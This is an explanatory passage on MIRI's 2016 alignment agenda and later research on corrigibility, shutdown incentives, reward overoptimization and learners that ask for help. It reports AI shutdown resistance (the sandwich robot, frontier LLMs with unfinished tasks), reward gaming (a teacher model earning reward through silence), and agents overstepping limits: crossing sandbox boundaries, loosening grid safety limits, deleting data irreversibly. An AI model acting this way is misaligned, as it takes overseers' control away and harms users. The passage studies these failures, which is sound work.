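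Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, found a problem that doesn't depend on enormous errors. The base model only imitates people, and its predictions of what they would do in an unfamiliar situation are uncertain. It must therefore give some probability to actions that no person would take, especially simple ones. Reinforcement learning can then make those actions common with only a small departure from the base model. Cohen and colleagues proved, for an idealized imitator, that after a simple event that has never happened before, a policy can nearly maximize reward while staying close to the base model, however safe the imitated people were. More training data reduces the problem extremely slowly.

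They also tried this on a real language model, which played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum. With an allowance of 20 nats per conversation, the model learned to say nothing so that the student would say nothing either. It used nats mostly at the start, because silence is easy to predict once it has begun. Another language model compared the transcripts and rated the base model's teaching better 89% of the time.

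With an allowance of 10 nats, the teacher was silent less often, but the judge still preferred the base model 85% of the time. A quantilizer that picks from the best 1 in 22,000 conversations also stays within 10 nats. The researchers doubted that even one in 22,000 real conversations contains a teacher who keeps answering the student with silence. The model therefore stayed close to its base model but did not behave like people do. The researchers proposed a base model that asks for help when it is unsure, but nobody yet knows how to build a practical version.

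Limited optimization may be better than either full optimization or none. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give conditions under which a sufficiently capable system that maximizes a fixed goal about outcomes will cause a catastrophe, unless its designers supply an impractical amount of information about what they want. In their example, a coding agent assigned to reduce power grid outages loosens the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns, which lowers the number of outages but risks a catastrophic blackout. They also prove that some optimization gives better results than none, which they call Goldilocks' Law. The theorem does not specify how much optimization is right for a particular system.

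### Removing the motive

A robot whose goal is to make a sandwich has a reason to keep people from switching it off, because it can't make the sandwich when it is off. Almost any goal gives a system a similar reason to stay on, and to acquire money, computing power and the goodwill of its programmers. The remaining approach to limiting side effects is to remove these instrumental incentives directly.

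Rewarding the system for shutting down when people want it to would work only if designers matched that reward exactly to the value of finishing the task, in every situation. Suppose finishing the task is worth 10 points. If shutting down on request is worth 12, the system does best by making people want to shut it down, perhaps by frightening them. If shutting down is worth only 8, the system does best by preventing the request.

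Taylor and colleagues set three conditions for a system whose objective people can switch:

- It has no incentive to cause or prevent the switch.
- It has an incentive to preserve its ability to change objectives later.
- It has reasonable beliefs about how its actions affect the switching mechanism.

These three conditions are hard to meet together. A system that is indifferent to the switch has no obvious reason to keep it in working order. A system that falsely believed nobody would ever use the switch would have no motive to interfere with it, but it would plan badly. The authors knew of no design that met all three.

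Another approach is to make the system uncertain about what its goal should be. If it believes that its operators know, it has a reason to let them correct it. This reason disappears once the system becomes confident, even if it is wrong. Taylor and colleagues gave the example of a system that becomes convinced that people ultimately value only the sensation of pleasure. It might then gather resources to put as many people as possible on opiates, and it would no longer have a reason to let them object.

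Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proved that no single reward can meet a standard set of shutdown criteria in every environment where the system can tamper with its reward and some catastrophes earn positive reward. Nayebi instead proposes a strict ranking of five goals: deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, having little impact and, last, doing the task. Unlike simple indifference, this ranking gives the system a reason to preserve the switch. Developers would still have to train accurate versions of all five goals.

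According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents in small grid worlds to be neutral about how long they run, and concluded that the method may be promising. Such an agent can prefer one outcome to another only if both take the same amount of time, so it has no reason to try to run longer.

Current language models sometimes behave like the sandwich robot. In *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs* (2026), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish reported that unfinished work can lead some leading models to resist shutdown. Another kind of test could check whether models stay within their sandbox, a closed test environment. Suppose that one model uses files from outside its sandbox in 40% of scenarios, and its successor in only 4%.

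That would be a large improvement in behaviour, but the test wouldn't show the reason for it. The newer model might have less motive to cross the boundary, might have learned that this particular boundary matters, or might have suspected it was being tested. Crossing the boundary wouldn't show that a model wants power either, since using the files might be the quickest way to finish the job. A better test of incentives would vary how much the model gains by breaking the rule and check whether it breaks the rule more often as the gain rises.

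### Tiny and toxic sandwiches

A robot could avoid harmful side effects and still make a sandwich that nobody wants, because an extremely small or poisonous sandwich can still count as a sandwich. Conservative concepts are meant to exclude such cases.

Taylor gives the example of an existing image classifier that correctly labelled a photograph as a panda with 57% confidence. After Ian Goodfellow and colleagues made a tiny change to the image, the classifier labelled it a gibbon with 99% confidence. Such inputs are called adversarial examples. They are especially dangerous when a system searches for whatever gets the highest score, because the search can find the classifier's mistakes.

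Taylor and colleagues considered a system that learns what a screwdriver is from 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects. The simplest rule that separates them may also accept a minuscule screwdriver, which is cheap to make and useless. The smallest concept that fits contains only the 10,000 example screwdrivers. The system can't copy any of those perfectly, so it would conclude that it can't make a screwdriver. A useful concept lies between these two, but Taylor and colleagues weren't sure that "conservative" describes a single natural kind of concept. Adding strange examples to the training data helps only partly, because people find them hard to label and the classifier will still have other weaknesses. One suggestion was to accept only unambiguously positive cases.

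Reward models for language models have the same weakness. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton trained models against an imperfect reward model and checked the results with a better one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that enough optimization can make the answers worse by the better model's standard. This happens both in reinforcement learning and when a system generates many answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

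A small example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how. A base model has three possible answers:

| Answer | How often the base model gives it | Real quality | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Overrated | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The learned score ranks the two common answers correctly, so it would look reliable in ordinary testing. It is wrong about the rare answer, and maximizing the score selects exactly that one. Applying a quantilizer to the same numbers shows what happens in between:

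| Method | Average learned score | Average real quality |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| Quantilizer, q = 51% | 0.621 | 0.880 |
| Quantilizer, q = 10% | 0.624 | 0.800 |
| Quantilizer, q = 2%, or maximizing | 0.640 | 0.400 |

The learned score rises at every step, while real quality rises and then collapses. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates a similar pattern in a model with five outputs, where real reward rises from 0.31 to 0.67 and then falls to 0.40.

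A conservative concept could prevent the collapse by rejecting any answer that the base model gives less than, say, 5% of the time. That would remove the overrated answer and leave the good one. But it would also remove every good answer that people rarely think of, which would include any cure for cancer.

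## When should a learner ask for help, and why did the work stop?

A system could ask a person about unusual cases, rather than reject them as a conservative concept does, if it could tell which cases its training had left ambiguous. Taylor and colleagues called the problem of identifying those cases inductive ambiguity identification. It is the only one of the eight directions that Taylor worked through in detail in the talk.

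### The tank parable

Taylor and colleagues illustrated the problem with a parable about the US Army, which supposedly built a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network did so well with so little training data that the researchers became suspicious. Every photograph of a Soviet tank came from a sunny day and every photograph of an American tank came from a cloudy one, so the network had learned to measure brightness. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich told them a similar story from his laboratory, which had made microscope slides for different bugs on different days. A classifier learned to identify the bugs by the size of the air bubbles on the slides.

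MIRI wanted a classifier that would detect that it had never seen a Soviet tank under cloud and ask a person for help. Existing methods fell short. Conformal prediction gives a set of possible labels that contains the right one about 95% of the time, which isn't enough if a single error could be a disaster. In active learning, the learner asks people to label the examples it would learn most from, but most versions assume either that the rule it has to learn is very simple or that new examples resemble the old ones. The Soviets could break the second assumption by disguising their tanks once they heard about the classifier.

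"Knows What It Knows" (KWIK) learning avoids that assumption. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, designed it for settings where the learner's own actions can affect which examples it sees. In Taylor's version, the learner plays a game:

1. Someone picks a true rule h\* from a set of hypotheses H.
2. An input x arrives. The correct answer is y = h\*(x), the probability that a person would label this input "1".
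3. The learner either gives an estimate ŷ or says "don't know".
4. If it gives an estimate and |ŷ − y| > ε, it loses the game. If it says "don't know", it sees one label, which is 1 with probability y, and the game goes on.

The learner has to avoid losing without saying "don't know" too often. To do this, it keeps every rule that has done well so far and answers only when those rules agree to within ε.

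Suppose that people label tanks consistently, so that y is always 0 or 1, and that H contains four rules for when to label a photograph "US":

| Label it "US" if | American, cloudy (training) | Soviet, sunny (training) | American, sunny (new) | Soviet, cloudy (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the tank is American | US | Soviet | US | Soviet |
| the sky is cloudy | US | Soviet | Soviet | US |
| both | US | Soviet | Soviet | Soviet |
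| either | US | Soviet | US | US |

All four rules fit the training photographs. They disagree about a new photograph of an American tank on a sunny day, so the learner asks. The answer "US" eliminates "cloudy" and "both". The remaining two rules disagree about a Soviet tank on a cloudy day, so the learner asks again. The answer "Soviet" eliminates "either", leaving only the correct rule after two questions. Because the learner asks only when its rules disagree, every answer eliminates at least one of them, so four rules lead to at most three questions.

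Inconsistent labels cost much more. If 70% of people would label a blurry photograph "US", one person's label reveals little about that figure. By a standard bound, Hoeffding's inequality, the number of labels that is enough to estimate a probability to within ε with confidence 1 − δ is

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For a single kind of photograph, an estimate within 0.1 at 95% confidence takes about 185 labels, and one within 0.01 takes about 18,400. If the answers for different kinds are unrelated, the learner needs that many new labels for each kind.

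A KWIK learner can still win with high probability if H is a small finite set or a low-dimensional set of linear rules. In 2016, nobody had an efficient method for anything as complex as a neural network.

### A rule that nobody listed

Now suppose that the people labelling the photographs care about who operates a tank, not who built it. Every tank so far has belonged to the army of the country that built it, so the labels are the same as before and the learner keeps the rule "American". It then sees a photograph of an American tank that Soviet troops have captured. None of its remaining rules gives a different label, so it wrongly labels the tank "US" without asking for help.

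KWIK learning rules this out by assuming realizability, meaning that the true rule is one of the learner's hypotheses. Taylor considered this assumption one of the method's main problems. She pointed out that the real universe won't be among the hypotheses, because they have to fit inside the learner. Designers could add a rule about who operates the tank, but they would have to think of it first.

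Taylor and colleagues wanted a learner that notices when the world contains patterns none of its hypotheses can model. The captured tank shows why this is hard, because the wrong rule makes no mistakes until the photograph arrives. An extension called agnostic KWIK learning handles some cases in which no hypothesis is correct, but even for linear rules, the number of labels it needs can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. If the number doubled with each dimension, 30 dimensions would require about a billion labels.

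### Learning from a flawed prior

Taylor's own approach was Bayesian. The learner starts with a prior Q, which gives each possible rule f a probability. Q is wrong in some way, and an unknown prior P is right. The aim is to do almost as well, on average, as a learner that knew P. This is hopeless if Q and P can differ in any way at all, so Taylor added a "grain of truth" assumption:

Q(f) ≥ P(f)/k for every rule f

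With k = 1,000, the learner may underestimate a rule's probability by a factor of up to 1,000. Equivalently, Q is a mixture in which P has a weight of 1/k, so one component of the learner's beliefs is right, but the learner doesn't know which.

This assumption limits the learner's total error. Log loss scores a prediction by the probability it gave to the label that turned out to be correct. A probability of 50% costs 1 bit, and a probability of 0.1% costs about 10. Q gives every rule at least 1/k of its true probability, so it also gives every sequence of labels at least 1/k of its true probability. It follows that

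total loss using Q ≤ total loss using P + log₂ k

For k = 1,000, the extra loss is at most about 10 bits, whether the learner makes a hundred predictions or a billion. But a single confident mistake could account for all 10 bits, and that mistake could cause a catastrophe even though the learner stayed within its bound. The learner therefore still needs a way to recognize dangerous cases and ask about them.

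The assumption doesn't solve the problem of the captured tank either. A learner that considers only the four rules in the table gives a probability of zero to the rule about who operates the tank. If that rule has any chance of being true, no value of k is large enough for the assumption to hold. The learner can give the true rule a very low probability, but not zero.

In MIRI's version of the talk, Taylor called the early results "somewhat promising". They suggested that a learner could do fairly well while avoiding catastrophes in at least some settings. She developed the ideas with Ryan Carey, who later tested quantilizers. In *Online Learning 1*, the learner consults experts that each suggest a correction to its prediction, and it picks the prediction that their combined advice would leave unchanged. Finding that prediction may take a lot of computation. A commenter pointed out that Blum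 and Mansour published a very similar idea in 2007.

Another result from the collaboration deals with catastrophes directly. At each step, the learner chooses an action and either tests it or uses it. Testing reveals the action's reward and risk, but the learner receives the reward only by using the action, which reveals nothing. A catastrophe causes a loss of 1/τ, where τ is the risk tolerance and might be as small as 10⁻²⁰. Ordinary methods handle this badly because their guarantees get worse in proportion to the largest possible loss.

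Their learner tests an action more often the riskier it might be, and only if the risk is above a certain level. The enormous penalty therefore drops out of the calculation. With high probability, the number of tests and the regret both grow no faster than T^(5/6) over T steps, whatever the risk tolerance. Regret is how far the learner falls short of the best single action. Ignoring constants, the bound allows about 100,000 tests in a million steps, or 10% of them, and this share falls slowly, reaching 1% at a trillion steps.

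The result requires an action that is always safe. Staying still is safe for many systems, but not for a self-driving car in traffic. The learner also needs estimates of how often to test each action. These estimates must never be too low, and their total must not be too high by more than a constant factor. This is a strong requirement, because a learner with such estimates already knows roughly where the danger is.

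### Asking a mentor

Later researchers replaced the tests with a mentor. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, ICML 2025) models a learner that sees a new input at each step and can either act or ask the mentor for help. If it asks, the mentor shows what they would do. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the product of these chances is the probability of getting through the whole run safely. The learner never observes these chances. The goal is for the learner to be almost as safe as the mentor while asking less and less often.

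Plaut, Zhu and Russell proved that if a learner's questions become rare, then in the worst case it is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even when the mentor never would. Their proof divides the possible inputs into many sections, each with its own safe action. The learner can't learn anything about one section by asking about another, so if it rarely asks, it has to guess in most of them.

Two assumptions make the problem solvable. The first is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that a learner could learn if catastrophes were impossible. The second, local generalization, is that doing what the mentor would do in a similar case is nearly as safe as doing what the mentor would do in the current one. If the two cases are a distance d apart, the chance of avoiding catastrophe differs by at most L × d, for some constant L.

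The learner predicts what the mentor would do, then looks for a similar earlier case in which the mentor did the same thing. If it finds none, it asks for help. Learning limits how many wrong predictions it makes, and the similarity rule limits the harm from each. As the run gets longer, the share of steps on which it asks for help and the total added risk of catastrophe both approach zero. A longer run has more opportunities for disaster, but the learner knows the length in advance and requires closer similarity when the run is longer.

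A successor paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), extended the guarantee to learners that must also earn reward when their actions have permanent effects. In its example, a learner must choose between two unfamiliar actions, one leading to "Heaven" and the other to "Hell", with no way back from either, and on its own it can only guess. A learner with a mentor can earn almost as much reward as the mentor on average and still become self-sufficient.

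Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. Its bound on the number of questions grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions in the input. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound for a million steps is about 32,000 questions in one dimension, 530,000 in ten and 930,000 in a hundred. An initial set of examples could reduce these numbers considerably.

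The guarantee still assumes realizability, because the learner needs a known class of policies that contains the mentor's. That is probably easier to satisfy than Taylor's version, since it concerns one person's choices and not the whole world. The difficulty is now in measuring similarity. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on an X-ray, 3 mm and 3.1 mm wide. If the risk of cancer jumps at 3 mm, a good measure has to treat these spots as very different. Similarly, a learner that compares tanks only by make and weather will treat the captured tank as completely familiar and won't ask for help. The guarantee assumes that the learner measures similarity perfectly, which is close to assuming that it can already detect ambiguity.

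A mentor may also be unavailable. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) studied a learner that can only follow an existing policy or do nothing. They proved that a learner that always acts on the first step can have infinite expected regret, and that no method works if every input is far from what the learner knows. Their learner experiments only near familiar inputs, in a region that grows with the length of the run. Its average regret approaches zero, but only if all inputs come independently from one fixed distribution. KWIK learning was attractive in 2016 because it didn't need that assumption.

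The closest descendant of Taylor's Bayesian approach is *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026). Its agent starts from a very broad prior and hands control to a mentor when its uncertainty makes optimization look risky. The paper proves that, while optimizing, the agent will not cause an event of any given simple kind unless a mentor has already caused one of that kind. The paper leaves computable approximations for future work, so this approach also remains theoretical.

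Current AI systems have no such guarantees, and they often fail to stop when they should. According to *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026), Kirichenko and colleagues compared two pairs of models in 2025 and found that training for reasoning made them 24% worse, on average, at declining to answer when they should. The models used extra thinking time to invent the missing context. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) examined unsafe actions by AI agents, such as overwriting files and deleting data. The agents acknowledged no risk in 97% of these cases, and 75% of the actions were irreversible. Noticing a mistake didn't help much, since agents in software engineering recovered from their first mistake 76% of the time whether or not they had noticed it.

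### The end of the agenda

Taylor had stopped working on the agenda when she wrote *Why I am not currently working on the AAMLS agenda*, a 2017 personal statement in which she reported slow progress. The only concrete work she listed was on inductive ambiguity identification, with Carey's help, and she thought this line was probably a dead end, though she wasn't highly confident. On many of the other problems, she and her colleagues had gained only a slightly better understanding, which was still vague.

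Her main explanation was that the problems were very hard. She had chosen them because they seemed important and plausibly solvable. Typically, an existing approach was flawed, and there was some vague reason to think a better one existed, such as that people somehow solve the problem. Researchers had started on the agent foundations problems with a much stronger sense that a solution must exist, and they had made more progress on them.

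It was also unclear what would count as a solution to some of the agenda's problems, such as environmental goals. Taylor came to believe that several essential problems were philosophically as well as mathematically hard. She thought turning current ideas into mathematics would fail because the ideas were confused.

Taylor also admitted that although she officially led the project, she mostly did other things. She worked on logical induction around September 2016, and then on why Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed. In early 2017 she turned to other philosophical questions and to strategy. She thought this was mostly the right decision, but regretted that it had made the official story somewhat misleading. Because the agenda never got the year of concentrated work that MIRI had announced, its slow progress is weaker evidence that the problems can't be solved. But it is hard to separate the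 lack of work from the difficulty of the problems, because Taylor suspected that the difficulty was part of why other work appealed to her more.

MIRI assessed its own progress similarly. For 2016, it had predicted a score of 3 for both error tolerance, which covered most of the agenda, and value specification. It gave itself a 1 for error tolerance and a 2 for value specification. Taylor and LaVictoire, two of the agenda's three main researchers, then left MIRI. In 2018, MIRI still considered the work important but "less obviously tractable".

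Taylor continued to recommend the 2016 paper, especially to people who hadn't yet thought much about AI safety. She advised newcomers from machine learning to start with the problems in it and in the other main agendas, and then to develop their own view of how to solve alignment as a whole. Every agenda she knew of, including her own, either contained "impossible" problems or left out large parts of the subject. She expected any solution to alignment to come from perspectives that didn't exist yet.
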